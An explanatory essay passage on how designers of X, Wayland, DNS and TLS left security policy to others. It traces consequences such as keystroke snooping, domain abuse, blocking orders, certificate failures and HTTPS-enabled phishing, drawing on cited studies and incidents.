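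The Therac-20, a radiation therapy machine, had hardware interlocks that prevented an overdose when its software went wrong, so the software had no dangerous effects. Engineers reused that software in the Therac-25, which relied on software instead of interlocks, and the software killed patients.

Leveson is right that no kernel or protocol can embed freedom from harm. The rule that no program can forge a capability can hold in a hospital or a bank, under any policy, but preventing deaths from wrong doses also depends on the hospital's staff, equipment and procedures. Components still matter, because the Therac-25 was deadly partly for lack of the interlocks, which are components too. Designers of a mechanism can embed a constraint that makes a particular harm much less likely.

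Leveson's argument is more troubling for the practice of deferring policy to others. She wants engineers to design the entire system, including its organizations and people, to prevent hazards. She credits this approach with much of the fall in aviation accidents, and says that many of the most effective improvements were social and organizational. Aviation regulators can ground an aircraft, but when designers of shared infrastructure leave policy to others, there may be nobody with comparable authority over the whole system.

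### X and Wayland

In 1984 two groups at MIT needed software to display windows on their computers. They built the X Window System, or X, which became the standard on Unix and Linux. A central program, the server, controls the screen, keyboard and mouse. Other programs connect to it, from the same computer or across a network, to draw their windows and receive what the user types.

In *The X Window System*, Scheifler and Gettys (1986) wrote that X should provide "hooks (mechanism) rather than religion (policy)". This idea became the project's motto, "Mechanism, not policy". They argued that no single interface was best, because communities had very different tastes and experts needed different things from novices. X therefore supplied the parts for making menus instead of one kind of menu, and left the arrangement of windows to a separate program, the window manager.

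This gave people plenty of choice about how their screens looked, but very little about security. *Securing The X Window System With SELinux* (Kilpatrick, Salamon and Vance, 2003) explains that the server limited which programs could connect but not what they could do afterwards. *Analysis of the X Protocol for Security Concerns* (Wiggins, 1996) examines the protocol's 120 requests for the harm a malicious program could do once connected. Such a program could record passwords by repeatedly asking the server which keys were down. It could place an invisible window over another program's window, collect the typing and then pass it on, so that the victim noticed nothing. It could also copy images of other windows or shut other programs down.

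No policy built on X could stop programs that shared a display from reading each other's keystrokes. Users could get that protection only by keeping a program off the display, for example by running a separate server for it. The designers left the look of the screen open, but in effect they fixed a security policy under which every connected program trusted every other. They do not seem to have done so deliberately. According to Kilpatrick and colleagues, they were thinking about compatibility and performance.

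In 1996 the X Consortium, which maintained X, designed a security extension that divided programs into trusted and untrusted. Untrusted programs could not spy on trusted ones but could still spy on each other. This made the protection of keystrokes an open property, but few people used the extension. In 2011 a user called marek filed a bug report, *GUI/App level isolation in Xserver/Linux*, after finding that a couple of commands would display everything he typed into other programs, including his bank's website. Daniel Stone, an X developer, replied that the extension already existed but was neglected "since no-one bothered using it". He recommended a newer, better-maintained one based on SELinux, a set of mandatory controls for Linux. Another user answered that he couldn't find a practical example of how to set it up.

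Stone also explained why the developers couldn't simply isolate every program. Keyboard shortcuts, pop-up menus, virtual keyboards and the clipboard all depended on programs having access to one another. The old extension had the same difficulty. OSNews describes tests by Peter Hofmann in which the extension stopped programs from recording keystrokes, but untrusted programs lost 3D graphics and users couldn't paste text copied from them anywhere else. A user who wanted protection had to find the extension, decide which programs to distrust and put up with the faults. Programmers had little reason to fix their programs for the few people who used it.

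The developers of Wayland, a protocol intended to replace X, changed the mechanism instead. *The status of Wayland security* (Edge, 2014) reports that an ordinary Wayland program cannot read what the user types into another program, fake the user's typing or capture all input for itself. Users get this protection without choosing anything, and developers who want their programs to run on Wayland have to work within it.

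However, some programs have good reasons to break these rules. A virtual keyboard has to generate typing, a screen reader has to read other windows, and a screen lock has to capture all input. The Wayland developer Martin Peres wanted users to be able to allow such exceptions, and worried that people would otherwise reject Wayland for taking away their freedom. He proposed interchangeable policy modules because Linux developers had never agreed on a single security policy. Keystroke protection is therefore part of Wayland's basic design, but it is only a default on a desktop that allows exceptions.

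Critics think Wayland's developers gave up too much for this. One commenter at OSNews argued that they could have kept X's features and put permission checks in front of them, which would have avoided years of trouble with screen sharing and similar tools. He also thought the threat had never been very serious and the new protection was easy to bypass. On an ordinary Linux desktop, a hostile program can steal keystrokes from other programs running under the same user's account by altering their settings and software libraries. Edge also acknowledges this weakness and notes that the Wayland protocol cannot prevent it. Preventing it requires the operating system to isolate programs from one another, the kind of support that Loscocco and colleagues had found missing in 1998.

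## What did the domain name system leave undecided, and who decided it?

The domain name system (DNS) turns names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. Its designers left most policy to whoever would run the system, whereas X's designers fixed a security policy without meaning to. Paul Mockapetris published the DNS design in 1983 and revised it in 1987, when the internet mainly connected universities, laboratories and military sites. Nearly everything people do online now depends on DNS.

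When someone types www.example.com into a browser, the lookup goes like this:

1. The browser asks a resolver, a server that looks up names for users. The user's internet provider or employer usually runs it. If the resolver has looked up the name recently, it replies from memory.
2. Otherwise the resolver asks a root server, which has the list of top-level domains such as .com and .de. The root server replies with the addresses of the servers for .com.
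3. The resolver asks one of those. It belongs to the registry for .com, the organization that keeps the master list of names ending in .com. The reply gives the servers that the holder of example.com has chosen.
4. The resolver asks one of the holder's servers, receives the address (say, 198.51.100.7) and passes it to the browser. It remembers the answer for a period that the holder sets.

A customer who wants a name on the master list pays a registrar, a retailer that sends the order to the registry. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit organization founded in 1998, decides which generic top-level domains exist, contracts with their registries and accredits the registrars. Country-code registries, such as the one for .de, make their own rules.

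In the domain name system, whoever controls one level of the hierarchy decides what goes beneath it. The 1980s design had no way to tell whether the answer to a lookup was genuine. It also had no rules about who deserved a name or who could refuse to look one up, and no check on what buyers wanted names for.

### Is the answer genuine?

A resolver accepted the first reply that matched its question, and the hardest detail for a forger to match was an identification number with 65,536 possible values. An attacker who guessed the number and replied before the real server could send everyone who used that resolver to a false address, such as one hosting a copy of their bank's website. But after a failed attempt, the resolver stored the genuine answer, so the attacker might have to wait hours or days for another chance.

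In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way for a forger to try again immediately after a wrong guess, and to take over the resolver's record for an entire domain. Software makers prepared a fix in secret and released it together that July. The fix made resolvers vary a second number in each question, so a forger had to guess both numbers. This made forgery much harder, but a resolver still had no proof of who had written a reply.

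DNSSEC, a set of extensions that the IETF first standardized in 1997 and later rewrote, provides that proof. The holder of example.com signs its records with a private key and publishes the matching public key. The .com registry publishes a signed fingerprint of that key, and the root does the same for the registry's key. A resolver that already has the root's public key can check each signature in turn and reject an altered reply. The root's records have been signed since July 2010.

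DNSSEC has two parts, signing the answers and validating the signatures (APNIC Labs, 2023). The holder of a name decides whether to sign, and the operator of a resolver decides whether to validate. *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (APNIC, 2026) puts validation at 36% in 2025 and secure delegation, which lets resolvers trace a name's signatures to the root, at only 7%. According to an article at CircleID, people usually quote the higher figure, although it largely reflects which resolvers internet providers use. *Some DNSSEC Measurements* (Huston, 2025) explains that APNIC counts users whose resolvers validate, not signed names. A user can therefore be among the 36% and still get no protection from DNSSEC when visiting a bank that has not signed its name.

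Counting by traffic makes little difference. TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026), a vendor's analysis of data from the network company Cloudflare, found that 9.9% of queries reached signed domains. Growth is also slow, as Verisign (2026), which runs the .com registry, reported about 795,000 more signed delegations between October 2025 and February 2026, roughly 0.2% of all registered names.

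Protection against forged answers therefore depends on choices by two parties who may never deal with each other. The default is to accept unsigned answers, because rejecting them would make more than nine-tenths of names stop working. APNIC's article attributes past reluctance to complicated software and to maintenance that easily broke things, and says that the tools are now much better. Holders may also see little to gain from signing, since customers would not notice it and a mistake can make the site unreachable.

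Even if everyone signed their domains and validated the answers they received, DNSSEC would prove only that an answer came from whoever holds the name. A fraudster who registers a misspelling of a bank's name can sign it too, and the signature would pass validation.

### Who may hold a name?

An airline, a maker of taps and a dental insurer can all use Delta as a trademark, because customers are unlikely to confuse them, but only one can have delta.com, because domain names must be unique. Early registries gave a name to whoever asked first. Jon Postel, who administered the top of the domain name system, wrote in 1994 that in a dispute over a name the registration authority should only give each side the other's contact details.

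Speculators soon registered companies' names and offered to sell them. In 1995 Network Solutions, then the only seller of .com names, began to suspend names at the request of anyone with an identical registered trademark. Warner Bros. invoked this policy against a small New Mexico computer company that held roadrunner.com. The policy was meant to stop speculators, but trademark owners could also use it against businesses that had an ordinary reason to choose the same word.

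In 1999 ICANN replaced the earlier dispute policy with the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy, which everyone who registers a generic domain name has to accept. To win, a trademark owner must prove that the name is identical or confusingly similar to the trademark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in the name, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. A panel of one or three people decides the case from written arguments. The panel can cancel the name or transfer it, but cannot award money, and either side can still go to court.

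The procedure is cheaper and faster than a lawsuit. The World Intellectual Property Organization, the best-known provider of panels, received more than 6,000 complaints in 2024. Complainants win the great majority of decided cases, though this doesn't prove bias, because many domain holders never reply. But the complainant chooses the provider, which gives providers a reason to please trademark owners. In 2001 the law professor Michael Geist found that complainants won about 83% of cases decided by a single panellist, whom the provider appoints, and about 60% of those decided by three, whom the parties help to choose. Part of that gap may exist because holders with a strong case are more willing to pay for a larger panel.

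In 2002, Clark and colleagues wrote, acknowledging the benefit of hindsight, that designers might have predicted the fight over trademarks. They imagined separate arrangements for trademarks, mailboxes and machines, so that a name expressing a trademark would do as little else as possible. A separate directory of brands would probably have attracted the same disputes, because companies would still have wanted customers to find them under a famous name. But a company that lost its place in the directory would have kept its email, which it can now lose along with its website if it loses its domain name.

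### Who stops fraudsters from registering names?

A bank can use the trademark procedure against a phishing site, which imitates a trusted organization to steal passwords or money. But a decision takes weeks, and the site may do its damage within an hour. The bank depends on the registrar or the registry for faster action. For years, ICANN's contracts did not make clear what registrars and registries had to do about a complaint, or how soon.

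In late 2023 registries approved stricter terms by 80% and registrars by 94%, according to GAC's *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, a briefing for the committee of governments that advises ICANN. Since 5 April 2024, a registry or registrar with actionable evidence that someone is using a name for abuse has had to act promptly to stop or disrupt it. Abuse here means phishing, malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers), pharming (secretly redirecting people to false sites), and spam that delivers any of these.

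ICANN opened 192 investigations in the first six months, according to its *Enforcement of Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse Mitigation Requirements* (2025). Its *Contractual Compliance Update* (2026) reports 463 investigations in the first twenty months, four formal breach notices under the new terms, and direct action against more than 22,000 names. By April 2026 the totals were nearly 530 investigations and more than 25,000 names, according to *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement*, the registrar NiceNIC's summary of ICANN's figures.

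The consulting firm Interisle (2026) found that 8.5 million of the 85 million generic domain names created in 2025 were on security providers' block lists by May 2026. ICANN's 25,000 names over two years equal about 0.3% of those 8.5 million. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because registrars also suspend names without ICANN's involvement, and ICANN's staff say they achieve more by making companies change their procedures. For example, one registry built new systems after a breach notice, then detected and dealt with over 450,000 malicious names within a few months. ICANN's Board has said that enforcement figures alone cannot measure the effect of the new terms, since they cover only the cases that reach ICANN.

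ICANN closed 97% of the abuse complaints it processed between July 2025 and June 2026 as invalid (ICANN, 2026). Almost half of these came in a single month, but the share would still be about 95% without that month. An invalid complaint may concern a real phishing site, because ICANN checks only whether the complaint falls within its contracts and whether the registrar met its obligations, not whether the reported fraud is happening. For example, some people complain to ICANN on the same day they write to the registrar, before the registrar has had time to act.

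ICANN can also end a registrar's accreditation. In April 2026 it sent termination notices to eleven registrars, but mainly for unpaid fees, according to its *Contractual Compliance Report* (2026). The Board has been cautious about other ways of pressuring companies. In 2023 it rejected a review team's recommendation to publish reports identifying the registries and registrars whose domain names contribute most to abuse.

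Under the 2024 terms, a registrar that finds one malicious name has no contractual duty to check the same customer's other names, so a fraudster with hundreds of them may lose only one at a time. GNSO's *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026), a draft from the body that makes policy for generic domains, proposes such a duty. It would cover only the names a registrar manages itself, so a fraudster could still spread a campaign across several registrars. GNSO has postponed work on a second proposal, which would restrict new customers' access to tools for registering names in bulk.

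### Price, bulk registration and phishing

The case for restricting those tools rests partly on a study that ICANN funded. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) examined why phishers favour some registrars and top-level domains over others. The researchers started with 534,000 web addresses that three phishing block lists had reported between August 2023 and January 2024. Many belonged to legitimate sites that criminals had hacked. To exclude these, the researchers kept only names registered within 90 days before the report and suspended by a registrar or registry within a month after it. About 28,000 names remained, and the researchers had detailed data on prices and services for 14,474 of them.

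Researchers recorded 73 features of the registrars and domains, including prices, payment methods and identity checks. They also opened accounts and tried to add suspicious names to their shopping carts. Two registrars refused names such as facebook-login-page. Another registrar's website automatically recommended the name for "a secure and official login page for Facebook users".

The main analysis covers 1,066 pairs of a registrar and a top-level domain, such as NameSilo and .top. If N is the expected number of phishing names for a pair, the model has the form

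ln N = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₄x₁₄

where each x is a feature and each b is a coefficient that the researchers estimated from the data. Raising a feature by one unit multiplies N by e to the power b, if the other features stay the same. The coefficient for discounts was 0.40, and e^0.40 is about 1.49, so each dollar of discount goes with 49% more phishing names.

| Feature | Difference in phishing names |
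|---|---|
| Automated registration or account creation (an API) | +401% |
| Free web hosting | +88% |
| Each dollar of discount | +49% |
| Each dollar off the price | +6.6% |
| Restrictions on who may register | −63% |
| Email or phone check before purchase | −70% |

In the model, promotional discounts are associated with the 49% increase, and lower registration fees with a much smaller one. The two figures are easy to confuse, and even the researchers' abstract links the 49% to lower registration fees. Interisle repeats this.

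All these figures are correlations, as ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) emphasizes. The model doesn't include a measure of a registrar's size. Large registrars have more customers of every kind and may be more likely to offer an API, so size could explain part of the fivefold difference. Free encryption certificates were associated with 81% fewer phishing names, even though phishers have good reason to want them, which suggests that the model reflects more than phishers' preferences.

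A second analysis accounts better for registrar size. The researchers compared the phishing names with about 15,400 apparently harmless ones, sampled to match registrars' market shares. Only discounts and restrictions clearly distinguished the groups. The researchers estimated that each dollar of discount was associated with 1.3% higher odds that a name was malicious, and restrictions with 19% lower odds. The phishing names were cheaper on average, at $4.71 against $8.62, but price made no clear difference once the model included the other features. APIs made no clear difference either, perhaps because honest customers like them as much as phishers do, or because 38 registrars are too few to show one.

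A study like this can show where phishers buy names and what those sellers have in common, but not what would happen if a registrar withdrew its API or stopped its discounts. Some sellers may offer discounts because honest customers avoid them, and phishers who lose one cheap source may find another. Nosyk and colleagues cite earlier research on China's .cn domain, whose registry raised its minimum price from about 15 cents to $10 and required documents from buyers. Spammers moved to other domains. ICANN adds that .cn is still among the most abused domains, while Denmark's .dk, which also verifies identity, has little abuse. ICANN also says such checks did not appear to deter legitimate buyers, but the researchers had no data on people who gave up before buying.

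One small trial tested whether reporting a phishing name gets it taken offline sooner. The researchers reported 768 names to 22 registrars, and these stayed online for an average of 70 minutes, compared with 61 minutes for names they did not report. Registrars may already have known about both groups from blocklists. Both averages leave out names that nobody suspended within a month. In Interisle's case studies, registrars and registries suspended only small percentages of the blocklisted names.

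### Does abuse follow the mechanism or the policies?

Resolvers look up every name in the same way, whatever its ending. If the mechanism determined how much fraud occurs, top-level domains should have similar rates of abuse. Interisle's figures for names created in 2025 are very different from one another:

| Top-level domain | New names | Blocklisted as malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 39,469,949 | 1,927,917 | 4.9% |
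| .xyz | 7,236,034 | 275,896 | 3.8% |
| .top | 5,193,483 | 1,793,822 | 34.6% |
| .mobi | 225,180 | 141,483 | 62.8% |

Registrars differ just as much. Five of them accounted for half of all blocklisted names, and at one registrar 88% of new names ended up on a blocklist. Interisle thinks sellers have little incentive to change this, because screening customers costs them money while the victims bear the losses from fraud.

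Some people in ICANN's policy discussions distrust these data. In comments circulated by Farzaneh (2026), Auerbach objected that Interisle calls a name malicious if it appears on a block list within 90 days of registration. He compared this to treating someone who buys a glass cutter as a burglar. Block lists may also include names more readily when they are in domains with a bad reputation, which would exaggerate the differences. But the lists also miss many names. ICANN's researchers found that for every three blocklisted names, two more seemed to come from the same batches. Interisle used that ratio, and an allowance for late listings, to project that criminals bought 16.8 million names in 2025, or 20% of the total. That projection is much less certain than the count of 8.5 million. Still, errors in the lists would have to be enormous to explain a sevenfold difference between .com and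 .top.

The mechanism makes fraud possible everywhere, and the policies of registries and registrars strongly affect where and how often it happens. Interisle found blocklisted names in 566 generic domains and at 88% of accredited registrars, so no common policy eliminates fraud. The effect of better policies on total fraud is harder to estimate, because fraudsters can move elsewhere, as the spammers at .cn did. A rule for all generic domains would leave them fewer places to go, but about 37% of the world's domain names have country-code endings, which ICANN's abuse rules do not cover.

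DNSSEC would have prevented none of these registrations. The buyers really did hold the names, so every signature would have been valid.

### Who may block a name?

Whoever runs a resolver can block lookups of a name or return a false answer. Companies use this to keep staff away from malware, and governments have ordered internet providers to use it against piracy, gambling and political opponents.

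In 2011, two bills in the US Congress, the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and its Senate counterpart PIPA, would have used this kind of blocking against foreign piracy sites. *A Deference to Protocol* (Whitt, 2013) describes the objections of network engineers, who accepted the aim of removing illegal copies with due process but predicted that users would easily bypass the filters and that innocent sites and users would be harmed. Filtering also conflicted with DNSSEC, because a program that validates signatures cannot distinguish a court-ordered false answer from a criminal's forgery.

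A House committee heard no technical experts at its hearing on SOPA. On 18 January 2012 more than 100,000 websites joined a protest, and about 14 million people emailed lawmakers. Neither bill reached a floor vote. Whitt, who worked for a subsidiary of Google, which had campaigned against the bills, thinks political pressure decided the matter rather than the engineers' arguments.

Most people used their internet provider's resolver without knowing it. Queries travelled unencrypted, so a provider could also read or alter those its customers sent to other resolvers. New standards in 2016 and 2018 let programs encrypt their queries, and browser makers then had to decide which resolver should receive them. In 2020 Mozilla began sending Firefox users in the United States to Cloudflare's resolver by default. Google's Chrome kept the user's existing resolver and encrypted the queries if that resolver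 allowed it. Both companies used the same protocol, but Mozilla's default took the choice of resolver away from the internet provider. British providers complained that this default would bypass parental filters and court-ordered blocks, and Mozilla did not adopt it in Britain.

Encryption hides a query from the network but not from the resolver, so European authorities turned to the companies that run public resolvers, which anyone can use. In May 2024 a Paris court, at the request of the broadcaster Canal+, ordered Google, Cloudflare and Cisco to block more than 100 domains that streamed sport illegally. Cisco withdrew its public resolver from France instead. A year later the court ordered providers of virtual private networks, which also let users get around blocks, to block such domains too.

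Italy has gone further with its Piracy Shield system, which began in 2024. Rights holders submit domain names and IP addresses that internet companies must block within 30 minutes. In October 2024 the system cut off part of Google Drive for several hours. In March 2025 a Milan court ordered Google to block pirate sites on its public DNS resolver, and in January 2026 the communications regulator announced a fine of more than €14 million against Cloudflare for failing to apply blocks.

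The engineers of 2011 were right that users would evade the filters and that lawful services would suffer. But they did not stop the policy, because when users found a way around a block, courts and regulators extended the block to another company. People with some technical skill can still run their own resolver, but most people will use the one their internet provider or browser maker chose and accept whatever it blocks.

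## How did TLS come to protect users, and what does it still leave out?

Most domain names still have no DNSSEC signature, yet criminals who forge DNS answers today seldom succeed in impersonating a website. The forged answer sends the visitor's browser to the criminal's server, but that server cannot prove to the browser that it holds the domain name. Browsers check for this proof as part of Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts web traffic for any address beginning with https. Netscape, an early browser maker, released the first version in 1995 under the name SSL, and the IETF published a successor as TLS in 1999.

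### The handshake

When someone opens https://example.com, the browser and the server begin with an exchange of messages called the handshake. In TLS 1.3, the current version, it goes roughly like this:

1. The browser sends a list of the ciphers (encryption methods) it supports. It also picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ mod p, the remainder after dividing gᵃ by a large prime p. Everyone can know g and p.
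2. The server chooses a cipher, picks its own secret b and sends gᵇ mod p. Each side can now compute gᵃᵇ mod p and turn it into a key. An eavesdropper who has seen both messages has no practical way to do the same.
3. The server sends its certificate, a file that links the name example.com to a public key. With the matching private key, it signs a record of the handshake.
4. The browser checks the signature, the expiry date, and whether the name in the certificate matches the name in the address. It also checks that an issuer it accepts has signed the certificate.
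5. If every check succeeds, the two sides encrypt everything they send from then on.

Most connections now use an elliptic curve instead of a large prime for the arithmetic in steps 1 and 2, but the principle is the same.

Anyone can make a certificate for example.com, so the protection depends on which issuers are on the browser's trust list. *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) describes the chain that a browser follows. An issuer signs the site's certificate with an intermediate certificate, which is itself signed with a root certificate that ships with the browser. Chrome's list covers 43 organizations, and in general any of them can issue a certificate for any domain name.

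### What the designers left to others

The 1999 specification left the designers of other protocols to decide when to start a handshake and how to interpret a certificate. It contained no list of trusted certificate authorities, so browser makers drew up their own. It defined ciphers of very different strengths, including some that encrypted nothing, and let the client and server choose. Website owners decided whether to use TLS at all. Most did not, because certificates cost money and, as Aas (2015) recalls in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware*, people thought of TLS as special protection for banks and shops.

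The designers of TLS had good reasons to leave some choices to others. A mail server needs different rules about names than a browser does, and a protocol with one fixed cipher would fail completely when somebody broke that cipher. But the early protocol protected secrecy from eavesdroppers only if several other parties chose well.

### Programs that skipped the checks

Programs other than browsers also use TLS. Shops use it to send card details to payment companies, and phone apps use it to reach their servers. In 2012 Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues, in *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, intercepted connections from such programs and presented certificates that the programs should have rejected, such as a genuine certificate for an unrelated name. Many programs accepted them. Georgiev and colleagues reported that the broken software included Amazon's and PayPal's kits for sending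 payment details and an Amazon library for controlling cloud servers.

The cryptography was mostly fine. Edge (2012) reports that the team blamed the interfaces programmers used to access it, which were easy to misuse. The best-known case was a setting in libcurl, a widely used library for transferring data. The value 0 turned off the check of the name, 2 turned it on, and 1 checked only that the certificate contained some name. Stenberg (2012), in *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, a message to the library's mailing list, explains that programmers mistook the setting for a yes-or-no switch and set it to "true", which the computer read as 1. The default was 2, so programmers who tried to turn the check on disabled a protection they already had. Stenberg, who maintains libcurl, soon made it reject the value 1.

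Sascha Fahl and colleagues found similar faults in phone apps the same year. Of 13,500 popular free Android apps, 1,074 contained code that might accept false certificates. The researchers attacked 100 of these and succeeded against 41.

### Ciphers kept for export

In the 1990s, US law restricted the strength of encryption in exported software, so SSL and TLS included deliberately weak ciphers. The government relaxed the rules in 2000, but many servers kept offering these ciphers, which no modern browser was supposed to select.

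In March 2015 researchers disclosed FREAK, an attack in which someone between browser and server altered the browser's opening message to request an export cipher. The server replied with a 512-bit key. Because of a bug, several major browsers accepted this key although they had not requested an export cipher. Breaking the key took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing, and servers often kept the same key for a long time. University of Michigan researchers scanned HTTPS servers and found that about 37% of those with browser-trusted certificates still supported the export cipher.

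Logjam, which David Adrian and colleagues published two months later, exploited a flaw in TLS itself rather than a browser bug. In the versions then in use, the server's signature did not cover the choice of cipher, so an attacker could change it undetected and force both sides to use a 512-bit prime. Most of the work of breaking the key exchange depends only on the prime, and 82% of the vulnerable servers shared the same one. After a week of preparation for that prime, the researchers could break a connection in about a minute. About 8% of HTTPS sites among the million most popular were vulnerable.

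The designers had kept the weak ciphers for people who were not allowed to use stronger ones. Keeping them available also endangered people who would never have chosen them, because an attacker could force their connections to use a weak cipher.

### DigiNotar

In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, and created at least 531 false ones. Somebody used one to impersonate Google to about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, and could have read those users' email. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July but did not tell the browser makers. The attack came to light in late August, when an Iranian user reported a warning in Chrome. The warning appeared because Chrome had a short built-in list of the issuers Google used for its own sites, and DigiNotar was not on it. Other browsers generally accepted the certificate, and Chrome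 accepted DigiNotar's false certificates for sites without such a list.

Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their trust lists within days, and the company was bankrupt by the end of September. The cryptography had worked throughout. Browsers were configured to trust DigiNotar's signatures, and the signatures were genuine.

### How browser makers came to write the rules

A browser is a control point, a place in a system where one party can impose policy on others. Nobody will buy a certificate that sets off a warning in Chrome or Safari, so issuers have to meet browser makers' conditions for inclusion on their trust lists. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each manage their list through a root programme, which requires issuers to undergo audits and report mistakes publicly.

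Issuers and browser makers also negotiate common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, founded in 2005. Its first rules for all web certificates took effect in 2012. A proposal needs support from two-thirds of the issuers that vote and more than half of the browser makers. In 2019 the forum voted on cutting the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 825 days to 398. Shorter lifetimes limit how long a stolen key or an outdated certificate remains useful, but they mean more work for customers. All seven browser makers that voted were in favour, but issuers voted against it by 20 to 11, so it failed. A few months later Apple announced that Safari would reject new certificates lasting more than 398 days. Other browser makers followed, and issuers had to comply. In 2025 Apple proposed cutting the limit to 47 days by 2029, and no issuer voted against it. The limit fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will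 fall to 100 in March 2027.

After DigiNotar, engineers at Google designed Certificate Transparency, which makes false certificates easier to discover. Issuers submit certificates to public logs run by several organizations. A log computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, of each certificate. It then hashes the fingerprints in pairs and repeats this with the results until a single value remains, which it signs. Changing or deleting an old entry would change that value, so anyone who had kept an earlier signed value could detect the tampering. Proving that a log of n certificates includes a particular one takes about log₂ n hashes, or about 30 for a billion certificates.

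Chrome has required evidence of logging for all new certificates since 2018, and Safari and Firefox later did the same. An issuer can still make a false certificate, but these browsers will reject it unless it comes with signed promises from log operators to publish it. Somebody then has to check the logs for false certificates. Google watches them for its own names, but a small business may not know the logs exist.

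The logs also gave browser makers evidence against careless issuers. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust, a large and long-established issuer, after years of broken rules and unkept promises to improve. Mozilla took similar action, and Entrust sold its public certificate business. Chrome also dropped the Austrian issuer GLOBALTRUST in 2024, and in 2025 it stopped accepting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Google dropped these issuers for poor compliance and did not accuse any of them of helping an attacker, whereas DigiNotar had lost its place after a security breach.

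### Encryption by default

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its allies. The IETF responded the following year with *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014), which records its consensus that large-scale, indiscriminate surveillance is an attack that protocol designers should make harder where they can. The paper defines an attack as behaviour that defeats the intentions of the people communicating, whatever the motive. It argues that a protocol cannot let in a benevolent eavesdropper and keep out a malicious one, because both do the same thing.

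This was a policy decision about mechanisms, and Farrell and Tschofenig acknowledged that the IETF does not control how people implement or deploy its standards. They also wrote that making networks unmanageable would be unacceptable, and they expected a balance to emerge from particular cases.

Other organizations helped websites adopt encryption. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer, began giving away certificates in 2015 and wrote software that obtained and renewed them automatically. Cloudflare had already started encrypting its customers' sites for free. Browser makers also pressed sites to encrypt. The IETF's 2015 standard for HTTP/2, a faster way to load pages, allowed unencrypted connections, but the major browsers supported it only over TLS. In 2018 Chrome began marking every unencrypted page "Not secure".

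*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS accounted for 30–45% of page loads in Chrome in 2015 and 95–99% around 2020, depending on the operating system. After that the share hardly changed. Much of the remainder is traffic to private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router, for which certificates are hard to obtain. Excluding this traffic raises the HTTPS share from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux and from 95% to 98% on Windows.

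But an attacker needs only one unencrypted connection, and the "Not secure" label appears after the page has loaded. Since 2022 Chrome has had a setting that asks permission before loading an unencrypted page, but users had to turn it on. In October 2026 Google made the setting the default for public sites (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, 2026). In an earlier trial, Thompson and colleagues found that the median user would see fewer than one warning a week. Android Authority's *Say goodbye to unsafe websites as Chrome makes key decision* (2025) notes that other browsers already offered similar modes, but Chrome has far more users.

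### TLS 1.3 and the banks

The IETF also changed the protocol itself, publishing TLS 1.3 in 2018. The new version defines five cipher combinations, while earlier versions had accumulated more than 300. It removed the export ciphers and other outdated methods, and the server's signature now covers the whole handshake, including the choice of cipher. Old servers and programs may still use TLS 1.2, so only connections that use TLS 1.3 have this protection.

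They also removed a method in which the browser encrypted a secret with the server's long-term key. Anyone who later obtained that key could decrypt every conversation they had recorded, which was useful to both spies and banks. In 2016 a technology group representing large US financial companies asked the IETF to keep the method. Its members recorded traffic inside their own data centres and decrypted it to investigate fraud, find malware and diagnose faults. Regulators required some of this monitoring, and the alternatives would be costly.

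The group's complaint was reasonable, since the companies owned the servers and wanted to read only their own traffic. But a browser cannot detect whether a copied key is held by the bank's fraud team or by a government. The IETF refused, and later proposals for optional inspection did not win enough support either. In 2018 ETSI, a European standards body, published a variant of TLS 1.3 in which the server reuses its secret b, so that a company can keep a copy and decrypt traffic. Companies can also inspect what employees do online by adding their own issuer to the trust lists on office computers. The IETF therefore made inspection harder, but companies can still arrange it on machines they control.

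### A robbery in which everything works

Suppose a bank uses the name mybank.example, and a criminal wants its customers' passwords.

1. The criminal registers mybank-login.example, and a registrar sells it without asking questions.
2. Software on the criminal's server requests a free certificate. To check that the applicant controls the name, the issuer asks for a file with certain contents at a certain address on the site. The criminal does control the name, so the check succeeds and the certificate arrives within seconds.
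3. The issuer records the certificate in the public logs, where the bank could find it if it were looking.
4. A customer receives a text message about a blocked payment and follows the link. DNS returns the right address for the name. The server proves that it holds the key, the names match, and the issuer is on the trust list.
5. The customer types in a password. TLS encrypts it so that nobody on the network can steal it, and delivers it to the criminal, who uses it at the real bank.

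No component failed, and TLS protected the customer from everyone except the party at the other end. It verified that party's name but could not check whether this was the party the customer meant to reach. This kind of fraud is now routine. According to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, 84% of phishing sites used HTTPS by the end of 2020.

A better mechanism can prevent part of this fraud. A passkey, a newer replacement for the password, works only at the domain name for which the user created it. The customer's device would have no passkey for mybank-login.example, however convincing the page looked. But this protection requires the bank to adopt passkeys and stop accepting passwords, and even then the criminal could ask for a card number.

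### Should issuers refuse criminals?

Before it opened, Let's Encrypt had to decide whether to refuse certificates to dangerous sites. Aas, who headed the organization behind it, argued that an ordinary certificate links a key to a name and does not show whether the site is honest. Issuers do not see a site's content, and even if they checked it, the owner could change it minutes later. Refusing a certificate also protects people poorly, because they just see a page without a padlock, while a browser with a list of dangerous sites can block the page. If one issuer is strict, criminals will go to another. And once every site needs a certificate to function, an issuer that refuses one is acting as a censor, and its mistakes can take lawful sites offline. Let's Encrypt nevertheless agreed to check applicants against Google's list of dangerous sites, then dropped the check in January 2019.

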